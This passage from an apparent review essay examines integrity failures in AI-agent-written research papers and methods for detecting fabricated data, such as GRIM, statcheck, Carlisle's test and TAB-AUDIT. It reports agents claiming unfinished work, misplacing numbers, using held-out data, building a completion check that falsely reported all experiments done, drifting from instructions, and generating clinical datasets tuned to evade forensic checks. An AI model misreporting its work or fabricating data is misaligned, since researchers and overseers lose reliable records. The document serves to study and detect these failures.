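The table shows the defects in the 114 papers that failed on integrity. A paper can have more than one. Lee and colleagues did not test how many of these defects a reader could find from the manuscript alone, so the last column is inferred from the kind of defect.

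| Defect | Papers | Visible in the manuscript? |
|---|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 | No |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Rarely, unless the paper contradicts itself |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't complete | 68 | Rarely |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 | Only if the methods section mentions it |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 | Often, if the tables give enough detail |
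| The paper misreports the baseline's results | 15 | Sometimes, by checking the original study |
| The code contains fixed values presented as computed results | 2 | No |

The three most common defects are also among the hardest to see. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' test, in which an AI auditor given only the papers did little better than guessing. A paper can report a large improvement over the baseline, results to several decimal places and a long list of experiments even when the code doesn't do what the paper describes.

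Part of the high failure rate comes from the rule that a single failed check fails the whole paper. Each paper faced about 18 integrity checks. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each check, only about 40% of its papers would pass them all. But the rule can't explain most of the failures. Six of the nine agents passed just 54% to 67% of their integrity checks on average, and none of their papers reached 90%. GPT-6-Astra did much better, with 11 of its 15 papers passing every check.

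The judge may have favoured that agent, since both ran on the same model. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again. It ranked the groups of agents in the same order, which is somewhat reassuring, but it passed 12 of the 30 on integrity, while the first judge had passed 6. If the two judges disagreed at the same rates across the whole collection, the second would fail about 84 papers instead of 114. Most papers would still fail, but the count depends heavily on the judge.

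No paper met the scientists' standard, but many of the criteria required a scientific success, such as beating an existing method by a stated margin, and 83 papers missed such targets. In one project, GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. It kept working on the method, then wrote a paper that reported the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too soon, but an honest report of a failed method is still useful to a reader who wants to know what is true.

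*How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* similarly found that all of its AI-written papers fell far short of the standard at leading venues. It had three coding agents write 39 papers each, then had all three review every paper alongside its code.

### Plans and sample sizes in these papers

*Into the Unknown* required records that would have made some signs of reliability easier to check. For some projects, these included a dated plan written before the agent ran its evaluation and a separate log for each repeated training run. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that agents failed 27% of checks on whether they had followed the method stated in advance.

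An agent's own checks can also report that it has completed its plan when it has not. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one. The agent then built its completion check from that program's list, so the check reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four of the planned ones had never started. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of 64 runs whose logs they read.

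The reported sample sizes were sometimes wrong too. In computational work, the sample size is often the number of times researchers repeat a training run with different random starting points. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a paper that reported ten such repetitions when the logs recorded nine, and another that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. A tenth repetition would barely change a standard error, so the first error probably did little damage by itself. But readers could not have found either error in the manuscript, and they would have no reason to think larger errors were easier to spot.

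### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most of the unsupported numbers in the papers were misattributed rather than fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had annotators trace numerical claims from 18 of the papers to the agents' result files. After they excluded numbers that weren't results, 211 claims remained, of which 53 lacked proper support. For 47 of the 53, the number appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other 6 numbers weren't in the files, but they might have come from calculations that the agent didn't save.

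The audit's sample included a disproportionate number of claims that looked easy to verify. After correcting for this, about 81% of the unsupported numbers were genuine values reported in the wrong place. The corrected figures suggest that between a quarter and a third of all reported results in these papers lacked proper support.

Some of the errors would change how a reader judged the finding. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its new method. Others reported the result of a single run as an average over several, or a standard deviation as an average error. In one case, a paper gave the overhead of a quantum circuit as 1.57, but the only match for that value was a log entry for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

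A misplaced number may have no relation to the claimed effect, unlike an estimate inflated by noise or selection. It can still look plausible because it came from a real experiment on a related question.

A test that only searched the result files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported claims. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. When it certified a claim, the annotators agreed in 78 of 85 cases. It did not certify roughly two-thirds of the supported claims, so an uncertified number may well be correct.

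The program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. It certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, although the judge rated that agent's integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5's main results were usually correct while many of its other numbers were hard to trace. They call this a hypothesis because they did not label enough of the agent's claims to test it. If they are right, checking the numbers in the abstract would give a reader too much confidence in the rest of the paper.

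### Four theories for every result

A paper can also mislead when all its numbers are correct. The finance researchers Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov searched for accounting measures that predict which shares will have higher returns. According to *Finance & Econometrics Applications*, on Velikov's website, they started with 30,000 candidate signals and kept 95. They then had Claude Opus 4.1 write four papers about each signal, each with a different theory to explain the same results. Penn State, where Velikov works, reports a total of 380 papers. The batch took about 12 hours.

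Writing the theory after finding a signal doesn't change the signal's p-value, but searching through 30,000 signals does change how to interpret it. Even if none of them had any predictive power, about 1,500 would pass a test at the 0.05 level, so the p-value of each signal that passes needs a correction for the search. If a signal is still highly significant after that correction, readers have good evidence that the pattern in past returns was not just luck, but they don't yet have evidence about what caused it.

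Only 95 of the 30,000 signals survived, or about 1 in 316. If someone had used a theory to pick one signal before anyone looked at the data, that signal's survival would be strong evidence for the theory, because a randomly picked signal would rarely survive. But the language model wrote theories only for signals that had already survived, and it would have written one for any signal on the list. Survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence for the theory.

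The four papers on each signal share the same data, p-value, effect size and sample size. If their explanations exclude one another, at most one can be right, so their average probability of being right can't exceed 25%. But a reader who finds only one of them sees a theory followed by a test that seems to confirm it. Psychologists call writing papers this way HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Language models remove most of the work of finding a plausible explanation and the literature to support it.

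A genuine preregistration would expose the problem only if it stated the theory, because an author who registered just the signal and the test could still add any theory later. A theory written afterwards can gain support if the author uses it to predict something they haven't yet examined and then tests that prediction.

### One pair of variables per paper

Novy-Marx and Velikov disclosed how many signals they tried. When many separate authors use the same public dataset, nobody counts how many analyses they try in total. The best-known example of such a dataset is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from thousands of Americans. A typical formulaic NHANES paper reports an association between one possible cause, such as a blood marker, and one health condition, such as depression.

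In a 2025 article in *PLOS Biology*, Suchak and colleagues found 341 papers of this kind. They counted an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to early October. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship of papers) contributed to the increase. The counts don't show how many of the papers AI wrote. But an agent could easily produce them, because the data are free and the template hardly changes.

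These papers often look reliable by the usual signs, with real data, small p-values and samples that can run to many thousands of people. Each paper tests one pair of variables, so its authors see no need to correct for multiple tests. But a survey with 200 possible causes and 50 conditions contains 10,000 pairs, and about 500 of them would be significant at the 0.05 level even if no two variables were related. Different authors could publish all of these false positives, each after running only one test.

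If authors published only significant results and none of the associations were real, the 190 papers from 2024 would imply about 3,800 tests. A simple correction for that many tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00001. Some of the associations are surely real, so 3,800 overstates how many tests authors needed to run, but someone reading a single paper still couldn't work out the right correction.

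Suchak and colleagues applied a less severe correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among accepted results, to 28 associations with depression. Only about half stayed significant. Even this correction accounts only for published associations, so it would be far too small if the 28 significant results came from 560 tests.

Most pairs of variables in a survey were never plausibly related, so the prior odds that any given pair is related are low. Unmeasured differences between people, such as income, can also create real associations between variables that don't affect each other.

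Suchak and colleagues found that many papers used only some of the available survey years without explaining why. Readers can look for this warning sign, because the authors may have chosen the years that gave the result they wanted. This can happen even when a sample looks large, such as 5,000 people from a survey that offers 30,000 comparable people.

### Whether the number of papers is rising

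The growth in NHANES papers doesn't extend to every field. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham finds no explosion of economics papers on the preprint server arXiv, though many economists post their working papers elsewhere, so his counts could miss a rise. The higher output of coding-agent users in Anthropic's survey isn't clear evidence of a rise, since they may have been more productive before they adopted the tools.

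In March 2026, Cunningham predicted from a supply-and-demand argument that submissions to economics journals would rise about fivefold as papers became easier to write. The arXiv figures don't yet support this. Health surveys may have been the easiest place to start, since authors can reuse one template with thousands of pairs of variables. A policy evaluation needs a particular policy and suitable data on places with and without it. APE shows that an agent can do that work too, so the difference between the fields may not last.

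Fewer papers would not necessarily mean fewer analyses, because an economist could use an agent to run a hundred analyses and still write one paper a year. The number of papers is a much better measure of the pressure on editors and reviewers than of how many analyses were tried to get each result.

### No replications in new data

Nobody seems to have replicated a large set of agent-written findings in new data. APE's "replication testing" appears to be reproduction, which means checking a paper's own analysis. The other audits measured whether an AI judge preferred a paper, whether the paper's numbers matched the logs, or whether the paper met a scientist's requirements.

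Without replications, there is no good way to sort the findings in agent-written papers into true and false ones, so nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for any of the four signs. Integrity checks can't replace replications, because a paper can pass every check and still report a chance result, or have a misplaced number in one table and still be correct in its main claim. The audits show that many agent-written papers are unreliable records of what the agents did, but they can't show whether a p-value below 0.001 predicts replication worse in those papers than in human ones.

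A first test does not have to be very large. In the 2015 psychology project, 63% of findings with p-values below 0.001 replicated, compared with 22% of the other significant findings. If the same difference held for agents' findings, a test with about 22 findings in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, the test would need nearly 800 replications in total for the same chance.

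Getting new data will be harder in some fields than in others. The computational studies in *Into the Unknown* could often use new random starting points or new materials. A state passes a particular law only once, so replicating an APE paper might mean finding a similar law elsewhere. New data on return predictors arrive every month, but a signal with a t-statistic of 3 over 50 years would need about 21 more years to reach an expected t-statistic of 1.96 in the new data alone, even if the original estimate were exactly right. Researchers could learn much sooner whether the 95 signals keep working on average by pooling the results, but they still wouldn't know which of the 380 papers had the right theory.

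## Statistical detection of fabricated data

A reader who doubts a paper can examine its numbers without collecting new data. Psychologists and medical researchers have devised statistical tests for signs of fabrication, mostly in response to fraud scandals. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) defines fabrication as intentionally creating false data to produce a desired outcome.

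P-hacking differs from fabrication because the data are genuine. If the memory-training team measures 20 outcomes and reports only the best one, the reported scores, means and p-value are all correct, and a test for fabrication should find nothing wrong. A fabricator can choose the p-value, effect size and sample size, and can even preregister a study and follow the plan exactly by inventing results that fit it. So none of the four signs gives much protection against fabrication.

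### Impossible and inconsistent numbers

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) uses the fact that a given number of whole-number answers can produce only certain averages. For example, a paper might report that 28 people rated their mood from 1 to 7, with a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 97 gives a mean of 3.46 after rounding, and a total of 98 gives 3.50, so no set of 28 ratings has a mean that rounds to 3.47.

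The mean of 28 whole-number answers can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals. A fabricator who picked the decimals at random would report an impossible mean 72% of the time, and would get five means past the test only about once in 580 attempts. With 90 answers, the chance of catching a single made-up mean drops to 10%. With 100 answers, the possible means are 0.01 apart, so every two-decimal mean is possible and the test is useless. The test is also useless if 28 people answer four questions each and the paper reports the average of all 112 answers.

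A failed test doesn't show why the numbers are wrong. A mean of 3.47 is possible with 30 answers, so the authors may have misstated the sample size. Nick Brown and James Heathers, who devised GRIM, applied it to 71 psychology articles and found at least one impossible mean in 36 of them. They obtained data for nine articles and confirmed an error in each. Most such errors are probably innocent, since only about 2% of scientists admit to misconduct in the surveys that Crone and Green cite.

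Another tool, statcheck, recomputes each p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) printed beside it. The memory study would report t(58) = 2.11 and p = 0.04, which agree. If a paper reported t(58) = 1.80 and p = 0.04, statcheck would normally flag it, because the correct p-value is about 0.08. The flag could be a false alarm, since 0.04 would be right for a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

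SPRITE works backwards from a mean and standard deviation to datasets that could have produced them. If 20 people answer on a scale from 1 to 7, a mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 3.08 are possible only if ten people answered 1 and ten answered 7, which would be a strange result for most questions. In a study from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab, SPRITE suggested that some children aged three to five must have eaten at least 46 carrots. SPRITE usually finds only some of the possible datasets, so its developers recommend using it alongside other checks.

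### Fraud and carelessness

These checks are better at finding mistakes than fraud. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) compared 70 psychology articles retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar articles. GRIM and GRIMMER, a related test for standard deviations, did no better than chance. Among the articles that statcheck could read, 17.6% of the retracted ones had an error that changed whether a result was significant, compared with 25.1% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.7, so such an error was, if anything, slight evidence against fraud.

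One explanation is that some fabricators invent the raw data and then analyse them normally. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for 55 of his publications, often made up entire datasets. Statistics calculated from an invented dataset are as consistent as those from a real one.

Effect size was the only measure that helped Crone tell the retracted articles (median 0.95 standard deviations) from the others (median 0.57). A reader who took large effects as a sign of reliability would therefore have trusted the fraudulent papers more. But effect size can help detect only fabricators who want impressive results.

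In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), Hartgerink and colleagues asked psychologists to fabricate data for two well-known experiments, then compared the results with genuine data from many laboratories. Effect sizes distinguished fabricated from genuine data fairly well, as did checking whether standard deviations were too similar. Simonsohn had used the standard deviation check on data from the psychologist Lawrence Sanna, in which groups had very different means but nearly identical standard deviations. Only about 15 in 100,000 simulated studies had standard deviations that similar. Even so, Hartgerink and colleagues advise against running such tests automatically across the literature, because fabricated data may look irregular in one respect but not in another. They also warn that a test may raise many false alarms, or miss many fabrications, if its assumptions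 don't hold.

### Baseline balance in randomized trials

In a randomized trial, the groups differ before treatment only by chance, so the p-values for baseline differences, such as in age or weight, should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The anaesthetist John Carlisle combines these into one p-value for the whole trial. If the two groups in the memory study had mean ages of 40.1 and 40.2, the p-value would be about 0.98, which is unremarkable on its own. But five unrelated baseline measures would all have p-values above 0.9 in only 1 in 100,000 trials. Someone who makes up group averages by hand can easily make them too similar or too different.

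The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 published trials and found extreme p-values in more than 80. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test flagged about 1.6% of the trials that had not been retracted. Some of these are probably false alarms. For example, a taller group will usually be heavier too, so combining the p-values for height and weight as if they were independent exaggerates the imbalance. The test can also detect honest mistakes. It gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹ for PREDIMED, a large diet trial that was retracted because of errors, not deceit.

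*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) gives some idea of the test's error rates. Carlisle, an editor at the journal, found false data in 73 of 526 trials submitted to it. Only 12 of the 73 (16%) had a baseline p-value of 0.01 or less, compared with 13 of the other 453 (3%). This implies a likelihood ratio of nearly 6, which is probably too high because early in the study Carlisle examined trials with low p-values most closely. After adjusting for whether he had seen the patient-level data, he found no clear association between the baseline p-value and false data.

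### Patient-level data

Carlisle obtained spreadsheets with each patient's measurements for 153 of the trials. He classed a trial as a "zombie" if he thought false data had fatally flawed it.

| Data available | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-level spreadsheet | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summaries only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

At first, Carlisle requested data only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal requested them for every trial from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts. These 153 trials are therefore not a random sample, but selection can't explain most of the gap between the two rows. Across all submissions, with or without spreadsheets, the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% before the policy change to 29% afterwards, and authors probably didn't become that much less honest so suddenly.

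The 44% figure does not estimate how common fraud is, because Carlisle's definition of false data included incorrect calculations. A trial could also be a zombie because its authors were incompetent. Mo and colleagues go further than Carlisle did when they describe the 26% as trials with fabricated data. Carlisle made all of the judgements himself, knowing where each trial came from.

A summary table is occasionally enough to expose a problem. One trial reported 32 percentages that all came from even numbers of patients, which would happen by chance about once in four billion trials. More often, the evidence was in the rows of the spreadsheet. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet for one trial the journal had already published, and its blocks of copied patients became obvious only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight.

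*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) found that identifying problematic submissions to *Anaesthesia* often depended on patient-level data, which readers usually can't get after publication.

### The GPT-4 eye-surgery dataset

In November 2023, the ophthalmologist Andrea Taloni and two colleagues published an experiment in which they used GPT-4 to fabricate clinical trial data. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) describes the dataset, which had 300 patients and compared two kinds of corneal transplant. The data showed better results for one operation, as the researchers had requested, although a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both.

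The journal *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the dataset. They found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and eye measurements before and after surgery were uncorrelated. Matthias Wjst, who examined the data separately in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, noticed that no values were missing and that some routine operations had taken place at weekends. But he didn't expect much correlation between vision before and after surgery. Without real data for comparison, even experts can disagree about whether a pattern is suspicious.

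Wilkinson was not very worried at the time. He told Hanson, in *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, that every GPT dataset he had seen would fail even modest scrutiny. He thought most fabricators had little skill and wouldn't know what to ask for. Taloni was more worried, because a fabricator was unlikely to stop after one prompt and could use more to fix any problems.

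In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. Forensic checks found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 tests (34%). They then gave the model more detailed instructions based on these results and had it produce 12 new datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication in the new data, and four datasets passed as authentic. Genuine data would fail about 5% of tests that used the conventional significance threshold.

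The checks still found problems in the other eight datasets. The improvement also relied on researchers who knew what forensic analysts look for. It's unclear whether a current agent could manage without such help, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and it's hard to see why a newer one would do worse.

### Numbers computed from a simulated dataset

Each test for published numbers can catch only certain kinds of fabricator.

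| Test | Fabricator it can catch |
|---|---|
| GRIM | Makes up a mean without calculating it from whole-number answers |
| Statcheck | Makes up a p-value separately from the test statistic |
| SPRITE | Picks a mean and standard deviation that don't suit the scale |
| Carlisle's test | Makes up baseline averages that are too similar or too different |

All four methods work best when someone makes up numbers one at a time. Numbers calculated from a complete simulated dataset are consistent with each other. The means are possible because they are averages of actual rows, and the p-values match the test statistics because the same software calculated both. If the simulation assigns its imaginary patients to groups at random, the baseline differences will look random. Mo and colleagues likewise say that GRIM, SPRITE and statcheck will miss plausible invented data if the fabricator calculates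 the statistics correctly.

A human fabricator had to do extra work to get this consistency, but an agent that analyses data by writing code gets it with almost none, because the code runs the same way on real and simulated data.

Passing these tests could be evidence of fabrication. If half of honest papers contained an impossible mean, as in Brown and Heathers's sample, and no papers with simulated data did, a clean GRIM result would be twice as common among the papers with simulated data. This difference should disappear as honest authors also use software to avoid such errors. Agents can still fail consistency checks by accident, since the audits often found genuine numbers in the wrong place.

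### Tables written without a dataset

Some AI systems write numbers directly into a paper without simulating any data. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) built a detector for tables made this way. They had language models write papers about language processing with invented results, and compared these papers with recent human-written papers on similar topics.

The detector uses a separate language model to measure how predictable a table's labels are and how predictable its numbers are. Invented tables tended to have conventional labels with unusual numbers. They also had more repeated values and smoother trends than real tables. Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables found the difference hard to see, with an AUC of only 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing.

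The detector was trained on papers by GPT-4o and had an AUC of 0.987 on papers by that model. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of human papers, it caught 93% of the fabricated ones. On papers by the newer GPT-5.2, the AUC fell to 0.883, and the detector caught only 22% at about the same false-alarm rate. If 2% of papers were fabricated, about 26% of flagged papers would be fabricated if the fabrications came from GPT-4o, but only about 8% if they came from GPT-5.2.

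The AUC overstates how well the detector would work in practice. An editor can't accuse many honest authors, so the useful measure is the share of fabricated papers the detector catches at a low false-alarm rate. That detection rate was already poor for GPT-5.2, and newer models might lower it further.

The comparison also can't show whether the detector responds to fabrication or just to AI writing, because every fabricated paper came from an AI and every genuine one from humans. An agent that ran real experiments might format its tables much like one that invented its results, but Huang and colleagues did not test any AI-written papers based on real experiments. Journals that receive both kinds of AI paper need to tell them apart.

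### Correlations between variables

Even if the published numbers agree, the simulated data behind them may not resemble real data. A fabricator can fairly easily get the average age and average hospital stay right, but may not know the many relationships between variables in a real dataset. Checking such correlations was among the better methods in the experiment by Hartgerink and colleagues.

*Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data* (Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models using data from patients with hip fractures. The study asked whether synthetic data could help researchers prepare their analyses, not whether anyone could detect it. The researchers gave three models the averages, spreads and ranges from 1,000 real patient records, but not the correlations, and asked each model to generate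 1,000 plausible patients.

| | Real data | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the means, in standard deviations | – | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| Correlation: amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Correlation: physical function at admission and discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Gemini matched the supplied means almost perfectly, but its correlations were off by 0.105 on average, about as much as the other two models'. Claude's dataset departed from the normal pattern in which patients who stay longer receive more rehabilitation, which someone with real records could easily notice. Its fabricated patients were also too predictable. A statistical model explained 63% of the variation in their physical function at discharge, compared with 26% for real patients.

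This is good evidence that a simulation can reproduce the summary table and still get the relationships between variables wrong. But each model produced only one dataset, and nobody had given it the correlations or asked for data that would withstand inspection. A model with better medical knowledge could make fewer errors.

Small samples also make such errors hard to detect. With 1,000 patients, the typical random error in a correlation is about 0.03, so a discrepancy of 0.1 stands out if the true value is well known. With 60 people, as in the memory study, the random error is about 0.13, and the same discrepancy would look like chance. New research questions, where a false finding would be most attractive, may have no real data to compare with.

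### Digit patterns

Some investigators look at digits. In many datasets that span several orders of magnitude, such as city populations, low first digits are more common than high ones. The Newcomb–Benford law gives the expected share of values with first digit d:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of values should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers may not reproduce this pattern. But the law doesn't apply to ages, test scores or answers on a seven-point scale. Crone and Green also note that a test needs at least 250 observations to have enough power.

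Digit tests have produced conflicting results. They did no better than chance on the fabricated psychology data that Hartgerink and colleagues collected. But *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* (2021) found that a machine-learning classifier could use digit frequencies to separate real tumour samples from simulated ones almost perfectly. Molecular data contain far more numbers than a typical psychology study, and the classifier had learned from labelled examples of fake data. The classifier might do much worse on data from an unfamiliar source, as TAB-AUDIT did with a new language model.

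Fabricators can also tailor their data to any published test. Mo and colleagues expect skilled fabricators to adapt as screening becomes routine, making each check weaker over time. Passing a check is weaker evidence that data are real once authors can run it before submitting, as with other automated manuscript checks, although careless fabricators will still fail.

### Records of data collection

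Real data also show traces of how they were collected, because patients miss appointments, clinics close at weekends and staff enter some values late. Someone fabricating a dataset can simulate dates and gaps, but this doesn't create matching records held by other people. Wjst pointed out that an investigation of the fake eye trial would find no entry in a study registry and no backup dataset.

Such records have exposed problems that calculations on the published numbers could not settle. Two COVID-19 papers based on data from the company Surgisphere were retracted after it emerged that all but one author had no access to the patient data, as Carlisle recounts. When investigators asked the psychologist Dirk Smeesters for his data, he said he had lost them when a home computer failed, so the committee could not check whether he had fabricated results or, as he admitted, only p-hacked them.

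Readers can also compare the hospitals within a trial, because a site that invents patients may have different patterns in its data from the rest. Single-centre trials don't allow this, and all the problematic trials that Bramley identified were single-centre. Records held by others are probably the hardest evidence for an agent to simulate, but readers can use them only if journals or funders require access.

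Even complete records can't guarantee that the answers in a dataset came from people. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 online survey responses as probably containing AI-written text, but around 16% of 400 responses from one additional company. The researchers who bought those 400 responses could preregister honestly, keep accurate records and calculate their statistics correctly, and still report a sample that includes dozens of people who didn't answer the questions themselves.

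## Trials of checks that are harder to satisfy falsely

Forensic tests are meant to find signs of a false result after it has been produced. Other checks are meant to make false results harder to produce or publish. Some, such as Registered Reports, commit authors to a method before anyone knows the results. Others record how authors searched for a result, repeat the analysis, or test the claim on new data. The value of these checks depends on how much harder it is for a false claim to pass than a true one, and on whether authors can learn to pass without being right.

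### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Authors can defeat preregistration by running the analysis before registering it, which is especially easy when a language model measures the outcome. If an author uses a model to assess from food diaries whether people ate less, the author can try a dozen prompts and register the one that gave the best result.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle their prompts and settings on current models, then register them with a rule for which future models qualify. The researchers would run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration, which they have had no chance to test.

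The researchers tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, which should be about half the time because there was no treatment in between. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a combination as a successful hack if its answer was at least 3 percentage points too high.

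A combination that hacked one model usually failed on the next model released. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks (74%) in the review task and 32 of 44 (73%) in the calorie task. Thomas and colleagues also followed the protocol themselves. They registered the experiment on March 25, 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had hacked the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

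With only 100 items, an answer can easily be 3 points too high by luck. In the calorie task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) were at least 3 points too high. Hacks carried over to the next model 27% of the time, so searching the older models gave an author almost no advantage over picking a combination at random. In the review task, hacks carried over 26% of the time, although only 12% of all results counted as hacks. Some prompts therefore produced hacks on more than one model, and an agent that optimized a prompt across every existing model might find better ones. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researchers simulated authors who registered whichever combination had worked best or most often so far.

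The protocol has little downside. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days, and when the researchers added real effects to the calorie data, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a second test on the same model.

Authors could get around the protocol by filing many registrations and reporting only one. If each hack has an independent 27% chance of carrying over, ten registrations have a 96% chance of producing at least one success. Some registries flag near-duplicates or eventually make every registration public, but these measures help only if readers check the registry. Another limitation is that the protocol tests only the measuring tool. If the people in a sample happened to eat less on the second day, every accurate model would produce the same chance result.

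### Registering experiments on AI agents

In some experiments, AI agents replace the human participants, for example in negotiations or economic games. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a registration form for these studies. Researchers would list the exact model version, its settings, the full prompts and the rules for handling refusals. They would also report how many prompts and models they had tried beforehand.

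Nobody seems to have tested whether the form makes findings more reliable, but Vaccaro shows why authors might need it. She ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. An author could report three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof of a general effect.

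Vaccaro quotes an objection from Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. She replies that the low cost is what makes an undisclosed search likely. But it also makes it easy to run the experiment first and register it afterwards. The preregistration form asks authors to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, and readers have to trust their answer.

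Vaccaro suggests that authors could register a set of versions and a rule for combining the results, which would leave them less to choose from later. Running the registered experiment on the next model would remove the need to trust the author about timing. This works only for claims about AI models in general, because a claim about how one particular model behaves can't be tested on a different one.

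### A logged search with held-out data

A journal could ask for a full record of a search instead of forbidding it. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) tested a simple way to produce such a record at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The agent works with four files: written instructions, one script it may edit, a scoring program it may not edit, and a log of every attempt. After the search ends, the researcher scores the chosen script once on held-out data that was never in the agent's workspace.

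Shin asked the agent for a better way to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total, using data up to 2016. The held-out data covered the 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025. The table shows errors relative to the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than the simple average.

| Method | Error on search data | Error on held-out data | Held-out error without 2020 |
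|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's search 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Agent's search 2 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agent's search 3 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Best small-group average from an earlier study | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

All three searches seemed to beat the simple average by a wide margin, but only two still beat it on the held-out data. The third failed there even though it had looked better than the first during the search. With only 36 quarters of data, the remaining two gains were not statistically significant, so the test was much better at exposing an inflated score than at confirming a real improvement.

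The log also showed that the agent had drifted from its instructions, which were to tune one existing method and not to combine it with others. As progress slowed, the agent moved towards other methods, and the winning script from the second search ranked the forecasters and corrected their biases. Shin could lock the scoring program's file to stop the agent from changing it, but nothing enforced the written instructions.

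The procedure needs no special software, and the log takes almost no effort to keep. An author could still run several logged searches and submit only one log. Even if the held-out data aren't in the language model's folder, its training may have covered events from that period, since recent models are trained on text about the 2020 recession and the recovery. Shin therefore describes the held-out results as a guardrail rather than proof.

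### Why held-out data wear out

Shin's rule is to score the held-out data only once. Each score reveals a little about the chance features of those data. An agent that sees many scores can therefore fit its method to those features without reading the data.

Suppose the held-out data are 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the agent sees only its total score. It submits random answers, keeps every set that scores above 50%, and reverses every set that scores below 50%. By luck alone, each resulting set is right about 51.3% of the time. The agent then combines the sets by majority vote. After k submissions on n questions, the combined score is approximately

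score = Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to that point. The score rises to about 60% after 100 submissions and 71% after 500. On new questions, the agent would still be right only half the time.

An agent that honestly revises its method after each held-out score also fits the method to the held-out data, though more slowly, because it keeps changes that happen to suit that data. Choosing the best of Shin's three searches by held-out score would have the same effect to a small degree. The second search was also the best on the search data, so a researcher could have chosen it without the held-out scores.

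Larger datasets last longer, since the formula depends on the number of submissions per question. Some data are slow to replace. The euro area produces four quarterly growth figures a year, so collecting another 36 would take nine years. A journal or data archive could make such data last by holding them itself, scoring each paper once and publishing every request. Readers would then not have to rely on an author's statement that the first score was the only one.

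### Reproducing papers in bulk

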